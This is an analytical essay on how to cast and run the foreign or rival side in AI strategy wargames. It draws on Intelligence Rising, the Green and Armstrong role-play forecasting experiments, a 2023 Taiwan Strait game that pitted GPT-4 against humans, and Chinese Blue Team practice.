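Ordinary participants are the easiest players to find, and Intelligence Rising has relied on them. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, one in France and one in Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. The other 38 usually had eight to twelve players and were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups, four AI companies and two insurers.

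Gruetzemacher and colleagues list only one game in Asia, played by a student group in Singapore in September 2020, and no client in China. Some players may still have been Chinese, since the list gives clients' locations, not players' nationalities. But the organisers found their groups by word of mouth, and they describe the typical player as younger, better educated and more affluent than average, and from Europe or North America.

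In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another fifteen, more than half were training for such work, and in fourteen more at least a couple of players belonged to one of these groups. So at least 39 of the 43 games included players with some AI expertise. The facilitators think this made the play more realistic, and on technical matters they are probably right. But a player who has trained a model, and can estimate what China would lose if it could no longer rent American chips abroad, may not know which body in Beijing would choose the response or how long it would take.

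Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no similar count for knowledge of China. The facilitators say the scenarios depend on their own background knowledge, but their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, so they may not have made up for any gap. A session could easily have run without anyone who had studied Chinese politics.

Players' knowledge also affected how they played. Those with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. In almost every game at least one actor championed AI safety, which the facilitators concede may have come from the players' own convictions. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams tended to spend most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitator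 had presented them as separate teams and no one had told them to cooperate. They presumably believed that this is how China works. A China specialist might have known when a Chinese company would stall or evade a ministry, and played the company that way.

The facilitators noticed that many players, most of them American or European, were much more comfortable playing Western actors than the Chinese government or a Chinese AI company. They also said that confident players did not clearly give more accurate portrayals. This is an impression, since nobody measured accuracy, but it matters for casting because an organiser will naturally pick the volunteer who seems sure of the part. Over the four years, players portrayed the various actors more confidently and arrived knowing more about AI risk, but they could have done both without learning anything about China.

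The best evidence of how hard it is to play a foreign side is the trouble Americans had switching between presidents of different parties. Intelligence Rising holds an American election every two turns, or four years of game time. A dice roll, adjusted for events such as civil unrest or a weak economy, decides the result, and the team may suddenly have to play a president of the other party. Part of the difficulty may come from having to switch so quickly, in the middle of a game.

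Portrayals of a new Republican president also varied a good deal between games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took this as a sign of real uncertainty about how such a president would act, but players who were simply guessing would produce the same variation.

### Experiments on role-playing and expertise

If few available players know the country, an organiser will want to know how much that knowledge matters. In the 2000s, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran experiments on how well people predict decisions in conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight real disputes.

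Green described each conflict as it stood before the decision, disguised the names, and drew up a short list of decisions the parties might have reached. Some university students read the description and picked the likeliest decision. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, made predictions from the same material. Other students took the roles of the parties and acted out the dispute, and Green treated the decision each group reached as a forecast. He discarded the answers of anyone who recognised the case. The figures below are the percentages of correct forecasts.

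| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union and the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Sports team owners and players, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers competing inside a corporation | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
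| Employee and employer, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over river water in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their employers | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The students in role beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. Green had added three of the disputes (the takeover, the pay grade and the river) because critics of his earlier work thought he might have picked cases that did not suit game theory. The game theorists did somewhat better on these three, getting 39 per cent right against 26 per cent on the other five, but the students were still well ahead. Experience did not help the game theorists. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest 29 per cent.

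Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 30 per cent for students judging alone, 40 per cent for students in role and 50 per cent for game theorists. An organiser who shares these expectations will pay for expert opinions and treat the role-play as an entertaining extra.

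Role-playing seems to improve predictions because the players interact. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party would see a conflict and then predict its decision. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. In Green's first study, from 2002, role-playing improved accuracy in five of six situations, according to *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on it. The exception was apparently the only situation in which the parties did not deal with each other directly or indirectly.

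Green and Armstrong, quoted in Management Issues' *In a crisis ignore the experts*, attribute this to the complexity of conflicts. The parties act and react many times and change as they do so, and one person cannot work through that alone. Taking a role may also change how a person reads the facts. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on their role, and others in which role-players interpreted their briefing material to suit their side. This would be a fault in a neutral analyst, but a player representing one party to a dispute probably should lean that way.

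Another of their studies compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, again on eight real conflicts. The experts included specialists in the subject of the dispute, in conflict and in forecasting, and they were confident in their answers, according to Overcoming Bias' *Elusive Conflict Experts*. They were right in 32 per cent of cases and undergraduates in 29 per cent, as INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reported. Management Issues reported that experts with less than five years' experience were right in 36 per cent of cases and those with more in 29 per cent.

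### How far the experiments apply to a Chinese team

These results do not show that an organiser can save the cost of a China specialist by seating students. Green and Armstrong had novices act out the conflicts, while the experts gave forecasts without acting anything out. The experiments show that acting out a conflict gives better forecasts than thinking about it, but not whether a specialist who plays the role would do better than a student who plays it.

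Only the river dispute was between governments. In 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, Syria and Iraq were massing troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia had called them together. Students played the two military dictatorships, and nine of their ten groups reached the decision the real governments made. That is encouraging for anyone without access to area experts, but this was one of the easier cases. Half the students who only read the description were also right, as were six of the game theorists' eight forecasts. Much of the answer was presumably in the description, which Green wrote long after the event, when it was clear which facts had mattered.

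The students did worst on the case of the Dutch artists, whose opponent was their own government. This is only one case, but a government handling its own citizens may be harder to play than one facing a foreign army. That would matter in an AI game, where many of a Chinese team's decisions are domestic, such as whether to take over a company or how to respond to unemployment.

Green's disguise also makes his results hard to transfer. None of the students knew they were playing Iraq and Syria, so they could not draw on their beliefs about Iraqis and Syrians and had to reason from the facts they were given, such as which side needed the water and how badly. A player in an AI strategy game knows from the start that the role is China, and draws on everything he or she has heard about China. Organisers who use ordinary participants could copy the disguise by renaming the countries and companies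 and revealing the real names halfway through. Most players would probably guess the real names before then. If the disguise lasted even a turn or two, any change in play after the reveal would show how much the players had relied on the brief and how much on their own ideas about China.

Green also scored the decisions that groups reached, which are weak evidence of any single player's role fidelity because two badly played roles can produce the right decision if their errors cancel out. And he scored each decision against a list of three to six possibilities, whereas a Chinese team in Intelligence Rising writes its own moves. We can't infer from an accuracy of 62 per cent on such a list how often a player would come up with the right move unprompted.

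Repetition is the part of the method that organisers can safely borrow. When Green combined the decisions of all the groups that had played a conflict, he got the right answer in seven of the eight cases, although a single group was often wrong. One session of an AI game with one Chinese team gives only one group's decisions. If ten teams with the same brief would make ten different choices, the organiser of that session would be reporting one of them as what China does.

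In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advised that role-players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. The students' success as Iraq and Syria is some evidence against this, but the advice is sensible for an organiser who cannot hide which country is which. It is harder to say in what respect they should be similar. A machine-learning engineer born in Shanghai shares a language and schooling with China's leaders, while a retired British permanent secretary, the civil servant in charge of a ministry, shares their experience of getting a proposal past rival departments and a preoccupied head of government. If the brief is weakest on how the government makes decisions, the civil servant may be the closer match.

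### Area experts and former officials

Area experts are most useful on the foreign side's constraints and how it makes decisions, which other players know least about. In a game about the rule on remote access to chips, a team playing China without a specialist will order the strongest companies to pool their capacity and assume that they obey. A specialist may know which ministry would have to give the order, who would object and how long a company could stall.

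Specialists disagree about Beijing's goals. One who believes that Beijing mainly wants wide adoption will play the frontier brief half-heartedly or argue with it, and one who thinks that a secret race is under way will do the same with the adoption brief. The other players are unlikely to argue with the specialist. If the only person in the room who reads Chinese says that Beijing would never accept inspections, the others will probably take that as fact, although Marshall Bouton's reading of the BJP in 1998 and the Kremlin specialists' reading of Khrushchev show that such judgments can be wrong. It helps to ask the specialist before the game what evidence would change their mind, and to give the answer to the control cell.

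An organiser should also ask where a player's expertise comes from. For the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), the anthropologist Rob Johnston spent two years studying American intelligence agencies and drew on hundreds of interviews. In the foreword, Gregory Treverton highlighted two of the findings. Analysts most often used limited brainstorming based on earlier analysis, which tends to confirm what they already think, and they needed many more opportunities to do fieldwork abroad. The expertise of someone who has read about China for twenty years in a Washington office may consist largely of other people's earlier judgements.

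Former officials of the player's own government have a more specific kind of knowledge. A retired American trade negotiator knows from dealing with Chinese counterparts, for instance, which questions they can answer at once and which they must refer to Beijing. Public documents contain little direct evidence of this kind about how a government decides. But the negotiator has never seen the argument in Beijing that produced the Chinese position. The knowledge also goes out of date. China's trade team took on the AI dialogue with Washington in 2026, so an official who retired in 2020 will not have seen how it handles the subject. Former officials who defended a policy towards China may also play the Chinese government as one on which that policy would have worked.

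Former officials of the foreign government would be better still, in principle. Former Soviet officials revealed private doubts about nuclear war that no outsider could have found in Soviet publications. But they talked after the Cold War, when they had less to fear. Chinese officials with similar knowledge serve a state that still exists. The few who leave and talk to foreigners have usually fallen out with it or have its permission to speak, and either would bias how they played the role.

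### Nationals of the country

A Chinese participant can correct a caricature on the spot. If an American player has a Politburo member threaten war over a trade complaint, someone who grew up with Chinese official language can point out that no Politburo member would talk like that. A Chinese participant can also read sources in the original, which matters because a single Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

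The risks fall mainly on the person invited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in their games. In around a third of the most recent ones, the Chinese team's need for chips led it to invade Taiwan and seize the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese citizen who takes the seat may therefore have to order an invasion or an act of espionage in front of strangers, some of whom may be taking notes. If the player has family in China or means to return there, a careless write-up could do real harm, and the organiser can't easily judge how much.

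There is a risk on the Western side too. The facilitators describe traditional spying in their games, such as the Chinese government bribing Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies. A Chinese engineer at a London laboratory might play such a game with colleagues on a company training day and be back at work with them the next morning. Few people in that position would feel free to play the move well, or to say they would rather not.

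All of this reduces the candour the organiser wanted. A player who feels exposed may only repeat Beijing's official position, while another may exaggerate Chinese aggression to avoid looking like an apologist. American officials who would talk frankly among themselves about Chinese theft may also become polite or vague once a Chinese participant is in the room.

Security clearance is a simpler obstacle. A game that uses classified material will usually exclude foreign nationals, so its Chinese team will often consist of people who have never lived in China. Organisers can avoid this by using only open sources, as the Hoover Institution did for its crisis simulation, and most AI strategy games lose little by doing so.

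Sharing a leader's nationality does not ensure insight into how that leader makes decisions. In 1998 only a small circle knew of India's plan to test nuclear weapons, and an Indian citizen outside it had no more warning than an American analyst. Americans in Intelligence Rising struggled to play a president from their own country. A Chinese doctoral student in Cambridge knows far more about Chinese life than the other players, but may know no more than they do about how Xi weighs a military report against one from the commerce ministry. Students who accept an invitation to play are also unusual in having chosen to study abroad and to spend an afternoon on AI risk. A player who left twenty years ago may have an outdated picture of the country.

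Some of these problems have simple remedies. An organiser can let nationals choose their role, including an American one, and tell them beforehand which kinds of move tend to come up. Players should be able to refuse a move without giving a reason, and nobody should record the session or name them afterwards. A Chinese reader can also comment privately on the role brief, which catches many of the same errors and exposes the reader only to the organiser. Letting people join remotely is less promising, because a video call may leave a record and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were often more engaged and creative when they met in person.

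A larger remedy would be to run the game in other countries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to run such games around the world, because attitudes to AI differ between countries. Suppose a Chinese university ran Intelligence Rising with its own students and facilitators, and the game included both the Chinese and US governments. Western organisers could then compare how Chinese and British students play Beijing. Seeing how Chinese students play Washington might be more informative, because Western organisers know enough about their own governments to judge the portrayal. They would learn roughly how well bright, interested students portray a foreign leadership, and could allow for similar errors when their own students play China.

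### The control cell, or an empty seat

The control cell already plays any actor that has no player, and it can play China when there are too few people. It knows the scenario and can keep the foreign side consistent from session to session. In Intelligence Rising, however, the facilitator also rules on whether actions succeed, so if the same person played China, the American team would be negotiating with the person who judges its moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that some games appoint separate adjudicators when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's fairness, and players have more reason for doubt when the facilitator also plays the adversary. Such a facilitator would also know every secret move the American team had made, which is one reason to keep the red cell apart from the rest of the game. If the control cell has to play China, it can write down China's move for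 each turn before it reads anyone else's.

The remaining option is to have no foreign player. Participants represent only their own government, ideally in posts they hold or have held, and the organisers announce Beijing's actions as news. Role fidelity is then about as high as it can be, because the players know their own goals, limits and procedures. This suits a question such as whether the American government could agree within a week on a response to a Chinese breakthrough. The script still includes assumptions about China, but anyone can read it afterwards and object to them, which is harder with a player's improvisation.

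Scripting the foreign government removes the interaction, which is probably what made role-playing so much more accurate in Green's experiments. A scripted government cannot bargain, misread an offer or change its mind, so the game can't show how a negotiation would go. The organisers can still learn something about mirror-imaging by asking the players, before each announcement, to write down what they expect Beijing to do next and why. Answers that amount to "what we would do" are easy to spot on paper.

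### Casting for training and for analysis

The table gives a rough guide to who should play.

| Who plays the foreign side | For training | For analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | Good, if the debrief covers where they guessed | Weak alone, useful for comparison with specialists |
| Area experts | Better as coaches to several teams than as players in one | Strong on constraints and decisions, partisan on goals |
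| Former officials | Good for teaching negotiation | Good on recent dealings, weaker with each year out of office |
| Nationals | Only as volunteers who can refuse a move | Best as private reviewers of the brief |
| Control cell | Acceptable for minor actors | Poor, because the player is also the referee |
| No foreign player | Good for rehearsing one's own government's response | Good on one's own government, silent on the other side's reactions |

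Ordinary participants do well in training games because the benefit comes from having to argue for a government they do not support. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe that playing different actors gives people a sense of those actors' motives and limits, and challenges simple stories about who leads in AI. This is their impression from watching players, and a separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way when they wrote. A weak Chinese team can do damage even in a training game, because players can leave with a simple story confirmed. An early version of the game had a remedy, a short meeting of 15 to 30 minutes in which the facilitator helped each player work out the role beforehand. An area expert could hold those meetings even if unable to attend the game.

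When a game is used for analysis, the main question is often where to put a single specialist. Suppose an organiser can afford one China expert and wants to run the game about the chip rule ten times with each of the two Chinese briefs. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, or a little over four and a half hours each, so twenty sessions would take about ninety hours. If the expert played in all of them, the organiser would get one person's opinion twenty times. If the expert instead corrected the briefs at the start, every session would improve, because every Chinese team works from one of them. The expert could then answer factual questions by telephone, such as whether a ministry can give a certain order, and leave the choices to the players.

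Those players would ideally include someone who has worked in a large bureaucracy and someone who understands AI development, since neither kind of knowledge replaces the other. Any remaining money should go to a few extra sessions in which specialists from opposite sides of the AGI dispute play China, each working from the same brief. If the specialists make much the same moves as the ordinary teams, the organiser has some reason to trust the twenty cheaper sessions. If they differ from each other as much as from everyone else, the results depend mostly on who played.

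## Running the red cell during play

In most Western AI games, the red cell, the group of players who represent the adversary, plays the Chinese government and often a Chinese company. Even a well-chosen team will play badly if it overhears the Americans' plans, or if the organisers overrule it whenever it does something awkward. Four rules protect the red cell from interference: its players stay apart from the other teams, receive only the information the real actor would have, are allowed to win, and write down a reason for every move.

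### Four working rules

The red cell should have its own room and deal with the other teams through written messages or arranged meetings. William McCarty-Little, who introduced wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room" (quoted in Sullivan 2024, *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*). Players who share a room learn things nobody meant to tell them, from a joke, a long silence or an argument about whether a threat is a bluff. A real government gets some of this from spies, but it gets less and can't be sure it is true. The Chinese company should also sit apart from the Chinese government. In Intelligence Rising the two teams usually planned at one table, so the facilitators could not see whether a company in a separate room would have gone along with the government.

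The Chinese team should know whatever Chinese officials can read in American newspapers and congressional testimony, which is a great deal, but not the American president's private instructions or the organisers' timetable of events. Sullivan thinks that Red, as American wargamers call the adversary, must sometimes understand Blue, their own side, as well as Blue understands itself. Red players often reach that level because they play the same war repeatedly, while most of Blue's officers are playing it for the first time. The U.S. Naval Institute published an open letter in the voice of the Navy's own Red players, who had noticed recurring patterns in their encounters with Blue teams, whichever country Red was representing.

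A red cell's familiarity with its opponents may be realistic in a war game, since Chinese planners study the American military closely. It is less realistic in an AI game. A red cell that has played ten sessions has learned how conference-goers play the American government, and may exploit habits that the real government does not have.

Freedom to win means that the red cell may make any move the real actor could make, including one that ends the scenario early. In 2025 researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported a computer simulation in which the opposing side lacked this freedom. In the simulation, a swarm of 27 drones had a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying a defending force like Taiwan's. Ruzic (2026) points out in *The wargaming signalling paradox* that the defenders followed a fixed script and could not learn or adapt, so the result applies only to that kind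 of enemy.

The red cell also needs freedom to depart from the foreign state's official plans. In a 1982 exercise called Ivy League, the United States rehearsed its response to a Soviet nuclear attack. Ronald Reagan played himself and, according to Sullivan, refused to board the aircraft from which he was supposed to command. Anyone playing him strictly by the official plan would have got him wrong. In an AI game, the red cell must also be free to make concessions, because players who think they have been cast as the villain may see signing an agreement as a failure.

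Before the control cell rules on a move, the players should write two or three sentences explaining why the actor would make it and which entry in the role brief supports it. Sullivan counts explaining Red's logic as part of the Red commander's job, and warns that a commander who cannot do it with tact and good humour can wreck a game. An explanation given at the end is good for teaching but weaker as evidence, because by then the players know how the move turned out.

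### The Taiwan Strait game of December 2023

A game at George Mason University in Virginia shows what happens when organisers apply these rules loosely. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how the university's National Security Institute compared human decisions with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Nine people, many of them former officials, played the deputies who prepare decisions for the American president in a crisis. GPT-4 played the same nine posts in a parallel game. Institute staff played China in both games, with instructions to answer each American side separately.

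The scenario, adapted from one by the Hoover Institution, is set in 2026. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes.

| Turn | Situation | Human team | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An American destroyer breaks down near Taiwan; Chinese ships surround it, and gunfire turns back a helicopter | Reach the ship, using lethal force if necessary | Respond only to direct threats and seek high-level talks |
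| 2 | China demands that American forces leave and threatens trade routes; cyberattacks hit Taiwan | Threaten to escort merchant ships; run a covert cyber operation against Chinese jamming | Sanction some Chinese commanders; strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences |
| 3 | China halts electronics exports worth $145 billion; a laser disables an American satellite; Chinese troops gather opposite the Kinmen and Matsu islands | Impose sweeping sanctions, including on Xi himself; prepare to escort ships; promise to defend Taiwan's main island | Raise military readiness, condemn China and explore legal remedies |
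| Result | | China pulls its troops back and reopens military contacts | China seizes the islands and keeps up its blockade |

In the game against GPT-4, China took Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones write in one heading that it decided to "invade Taiwan", which overstates what it did. The players' debriefs suggested that the red cell had judged the human team more willing to fight than GPT-4. On that reading, American firmness deterred China and caution led it to attack.

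The same red cell played each game once and made a single final decision against each opponent, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two results came from American tactics and how much from the judgement of a few staff members that day. Another red cell might have taken the islands in both games, or in neither.

Jaffer and Jones also acknowledge that the red cell was "not fully separated" from the game, and they mention conversations during the human team's meetings. The red cell therefore had some contact with the human team, whereas GPT-4 could show resolve only through text. The staff presumably also knew which opponent was the machine. They might have taken a threat from a former official more seriously than the same threat from a language model, and the study was not designed to detect this.

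What happened to the islands makes the result even harder to interpret. The human team had decided that it could not defend Kinmen and Matsu and withheld permission to use force there. On the last turn, GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid response in case China escalated near them. Yet China seized the islands from GPT-4 and left them alone when it played the human team. Jaffer and Jones explain that GPT-4 changed its approach too late to alter the red cell's view of it. They add that the human team may even have looked readier for war because it concentrated on the main island. Both explanations are possible, but they rest on what the players said afterwards. If the red cell had written down its reason before each move, the record would have shown what it believed at the time and whether it had picked that up from the other room.

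It is also unclear how many of China's moves the red cell chose. Jaffer and Jones describe the same Chinese response to both American teams after each of the first two turns, although the teams had behaved quite differently. The institute's staff also introduced new facts halfway through a turn, including Chinese actions such as moving the troops opposite the islands. Judging this China's role fidelity requires knowing which decisions came from players and which from the script.

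Jaffer and Jones themselves raise the possibility of mirror-imaging, because Americans were playing China. They do not say what form it might have taken, but the red cell's final retreat is a possible example. The human team had just sanctioned Xi by name and was ready to cut a major Chinese bank off from SWIFT, the international payments network. Americans who believe in deterrence would expect an opponent to give way. A Chinese leadership might do so too, or it might see a public retreat after a personal insult to Xi as its most dangerous choice. Jaffer and Jones explain the retreat mainly by the red cell's estimate of American resolve, and they do not describe how the red cell weighed the domestic consequences of retreating.

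They recommend more iterations and "more rigor around the Red Teams". An organiser could start by repeating the game with several red cells, giving China every American decision in the same written format, and hiding which committee was human.

### When the red cell is winning

Organisers may also be tempted to interfere when the red cell plays too well. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American wargame meant to validate a new way for the armed services to fight together. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red cell and exposed flaws in the concept. According to Sullivan, the leaders of Joint Forces Command decided that this could never happen, restarted the game and put heavy constraints on Red. It became a public embarrassment, and Sullivan treats it as an example of how not to use a wargame.

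Sullivan tells the story as a Red commander who sympathises with Van Riper. The objection he attributes to the organisers has some merit, because a red cell can win by exploiting the rules of a game in ways that no real force could copy. Restarting also has a practical purpose, since if the enemy wins on the first morning, everyone who came to practise the later stages has nothing to do.

A constraint on the red cell should reflect a limit on the real adversary, not just protect the organisers' plan. One check is to ask whether the control cell would impose the same constraint if Red were losing. If the control cell does restart the game, it should keep the first result on record as a valid result, announce the new limits, and let the red cell attach its objections to the final report. The second run can show how the plan performs if the enemy doesn't do what defeated it the first time, but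 it cannot show that the plan works.

Suppose the Chinese team steals the leading American laboratory's best model in the first hour of an AI game. The organisers have prepared four more hours of material about a close race, and the easiest way to save it is to rule that the theft failed. If they would have let the same theft succeed in the last turn, that ruling misrepresents China for the sake of the schedule. They could instead play out the consequences for one turn, then restart the game with better American security.

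Sullivan borrows three conditions for a useful red cell from Micah Zenko, who writes about red teams. The home side must admit that it may have weaknesses, find the best Red players it can, and let them report their findings truthfully. Players who care about AI risk may struggle with the third condition in a different way from officers. If the Chinese team concludes that China gains by cheating on a safety agreement, some people in the room will want that to be false.

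A red cell that is allowed to win can still misrepresent the side it plays. An American playing without constraints can portray China as bolder and better coordinated than it is, and the other players may take their defeat as proof of realism.

### How rulings portray the foreign state

The control cell's rulings also shape the foreign side, for example on nationalisation in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that an American team trying to nationalise an AI company may face an extra check, in which the facilitator either tests the country's internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress, or sets the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a legal challenge. They list no comparable check for China, where they describe full nationalisation as acceptable and often an advantage. In one of their examples, China nationalises the technology company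 Baidu and gains a decisive lead in cyber power.

There is some basis for making nationalisation easier for the Chinese team than for the American one, since an American president faces Congress and the courts. But in China engineers might still leave or work less hard for the state, and ministries might fight over who controls the company. If the rules leave out these problems, the Chinese team has an unrealistic advantage that careful role-playing can't correct. Its players soon learn that nationalisation works and use it more often.

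The facilitators' observations therefore partly reflect their own rulings. They report that China is generally more successful than the United States at coordinating the safe development of advanced AI at home, largely because it can nationalise its companies more easily. They also describe China as more consistent and predictable. Yet the American government has to get through elections, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention no equivalent upheaval for Beijing. Chinese politics also has shocks. Ruzic notes that nine senior military leaders lost their posts in 2024 and 2025, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A game that uses dice to decide American elections could also use them to decide whether there is a purge in Beijing.

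The facilitators acknowledge that they ruled on nationalisation in slightly different ways and that, as designers and referees, they steered the story both openly and unintentionally. This is helpful to know, but it doesn't show how often a different ruling would have changed the ending.

Rulings on politics are harder to check than rulings on battles. Ruzic argues that wargames model physical combat fairly well, because there is a long record of how weapons perform, but struggle to model will and loyalty. He cites a British Ministry of Defence handbook on influence wargaming, which warns that outsiders may have a limited understanding of local attitudes and that people's views can shift quickly as events occur. A control cell in London or Washington is such an outsider when it decides how Chinese engineers respond to a state takeover.

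Organisers can partly remedy this by writing the rulings for common moves before the game, with the two countries side by side. For nationalisation, they would ask who in each country could block the move, how long it would take and what the government would lose. The answers may differ, but each should have a source or the label "assumption". Facilitators running a series of games can then reuse the rulings, or change one to see whether it matters.

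### How Chinese games portray Americans

Chinese officers also have to portray foreign opponents, but in their wargames Red is China and Blue is the enemy, with Green for third parties. The Chinese navy trains its commanders at the Naval Command College in Nanjing, which set up a Blue Team Center in 2012. According to Martinson (2024), in *The PLA Navy's Blue Team Center Games for War*, the navy knew that a game is only as good as its enemy, so it built a permanent corps of experts, now more than thirty, to study possible opponents and play them. Martinson's *War Without Surprises* describes how they study the organisation and leadership culture of foreign forces as well as their tactics. They also join the enemy teams in a game of seven to ten days that the college holds every winter.

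A standing corps did not eliminate mirror-imaging. Ruzic, relying on Martinson's work, reports that in 2017 the center criticised its own research as "not deep, not thorough, and not professional". Its experts had analysed adversaries from a Chinese point of view and given them Chinese command systems and fighting methods, so some games turned into "Red vs. Red" contests. Martinson observed that such problems are not unique to China and that he could not tell how far the center had since fixed them. Ruzic's account is second-hand and the admission is nine years old, but organisations seldom accuse themselves of mirror-imaging, and this admission came from people whose full-time job was to avoid it.

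China has since put a good deal of effort into the units that play the enemy in training. *One Force, Two Force, Red Force, Blue Force* (Dahm, 2024) describes the navy's attempt to professionalise these units, as well as the companies that make their equipment. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (T2COM, 2026), an American army paper, reports a similar expansion across the armed forces. Units can buy replicas of American radars, but reproducing an argument in the White House is probably harder.

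The Americans in the Nanjing games have recognisable habits. They jam Chinese communications and sensors, pass intelligence to their partners, and invent legalistic reasons for staying near the fighting. In the 2021 Taiwan game, the American side declared no-fly and no-sail zones next to the island to protect a humanitarian corridor, then used electronic warfare to cut off the battlefield.

Jaffer and Jones observed that the human team in the Virginia game invoked international law mainly to justify more aggressive tactics, so the players in Nanjing had noticed something real about how Americans act in a crisis. An American officer might still call their portrayal a caricature, since in Washington freedom of navigation is a sincere legal principle. The players may or may not have understood that Americans believe the argument, and that belief affects what an American government would be willing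 to trade.

China's side won the 2021 game, and its student commander credited China's advantage in joint strikes near its own coast. The referees may have favoured China, since the college's senior faculty direct these games and its experts help to play the enemy. But the result alone is poor evidence of bias, because American officers also describe losing games to a capable adversary. The reasons the American side gave for its moves would be better evidence.

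### Checks during play

The experience in Nanjing suggests that expertise and good intentions are not enough to ensure a faithful portrayal, and that the control cell should test the portrayal during play. Three checks are quick enough for an afternoon's game.

The simplest check is to ask, before ruling on an important move, which domestic constraint it faces. The facilitator might say, "Who in Beijing would object to this, and what would you have to give them?" Players easily forget such people, even in their own government. In one of Sullivan's games, a senior Pentagon appointee played the American president, and the Blue officers were taken aback when he withheld permission to strike a nuclear-armed enemy. He told them afterwards that they had been asking for the most consequential decision any president would ever make. Facilitators should ask every team this question, because questioning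 only China would disadvantage that team.

In a useful variation, students at the Naval Command College give mock press conferences in which they explain and defend their side's actions. If the Chinese team in an AI game had to tell a Chinese audience that it was retreating, or had agreed to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, the players would soon find out whether they had considered that audience.

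Consulting the China expert by telephone is another check. The red cell should send each question in writing through the control cell, and the expert should state a confidence level with each answer. If no answer comes within five minutes, play continues and the control cell records the gap as an assumption.

For the remaining check, the red cell pauses briefly to write down the best alternative it rejected and why. Players tend to settle on the move that feels natural, and mirror-imaging feels natural to the person doing it. If their reason would apply equally to an American government, the players may have reasoned as Americans, though the government they represent may also share the concern. If their reason is that "the Chinese would never do that", they may be playing a caricature.

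An entry for the last turn of the Taiwan Strait game might have looked like this, with all details invented except the move.

> **Move:** Pull back the troops opposite the islands and reopen military contacts.
> **Reason:** The Americans say they will defend Taiwan, and a war now would hurt us more than waiting.
> **Who would object:** The commanders who moved the troops, and whoever has to explain a retreat just after sanctions on Xi.
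> **Rejected alternative:** Leave the troops in place, don't attack, and offer talks.
> **Why rejected:** It would look like a bluff, and we wouldn't believe a government that did that.

A facilitator reading the last line would ask who "we" refers to. If it refers to a few people who work at an institute in Virginia, the control cell has a reason to call the expert before it rules.

Together, these checks could slow a game so much that players lose interest. They may also push players towards moves that are easy to justify in writing, when real leaders sometimes act out of anger or exhaustion. It is sensible to require the full form only for moves that a government could not easily reverse, such as an attack, the theft of a model or withdrawal from a treaty, and to ask for a sentence of explanation for other moves.

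## Playing a rival AI lab

The adversary in an AI strategy game can also be a company. Players represent OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, sometimes while working for one of the others. Recent sessions of Intelligence Rising have included roles for firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek as well as the American and Chinese governments, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

A Western player who represents Beijing knows the role is foreign and may ask for help with it. Someone playing a rival lab has much less reason to ask, because they speak the same language as the rival's staff, read the same papers, go to the same conferences and may have friends at the lab. "If I were running Anthropic" sounds like ordinary shop talk, without the presumption of "if I were running the Indian Government." A researcher at one lab can easily assume that a competitor plans its releases, trusts its safety tests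 and worries about money just as their own employer does.

The companies differ in ways that should affect play. Google's AI spending sits inside Alphabet, xAI has ties to Elon Musk's other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in October 2026, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported. A lab that must keep raising money from investors probably can't absorb a six-month delay as easily as a division of a profitable conglomerate.

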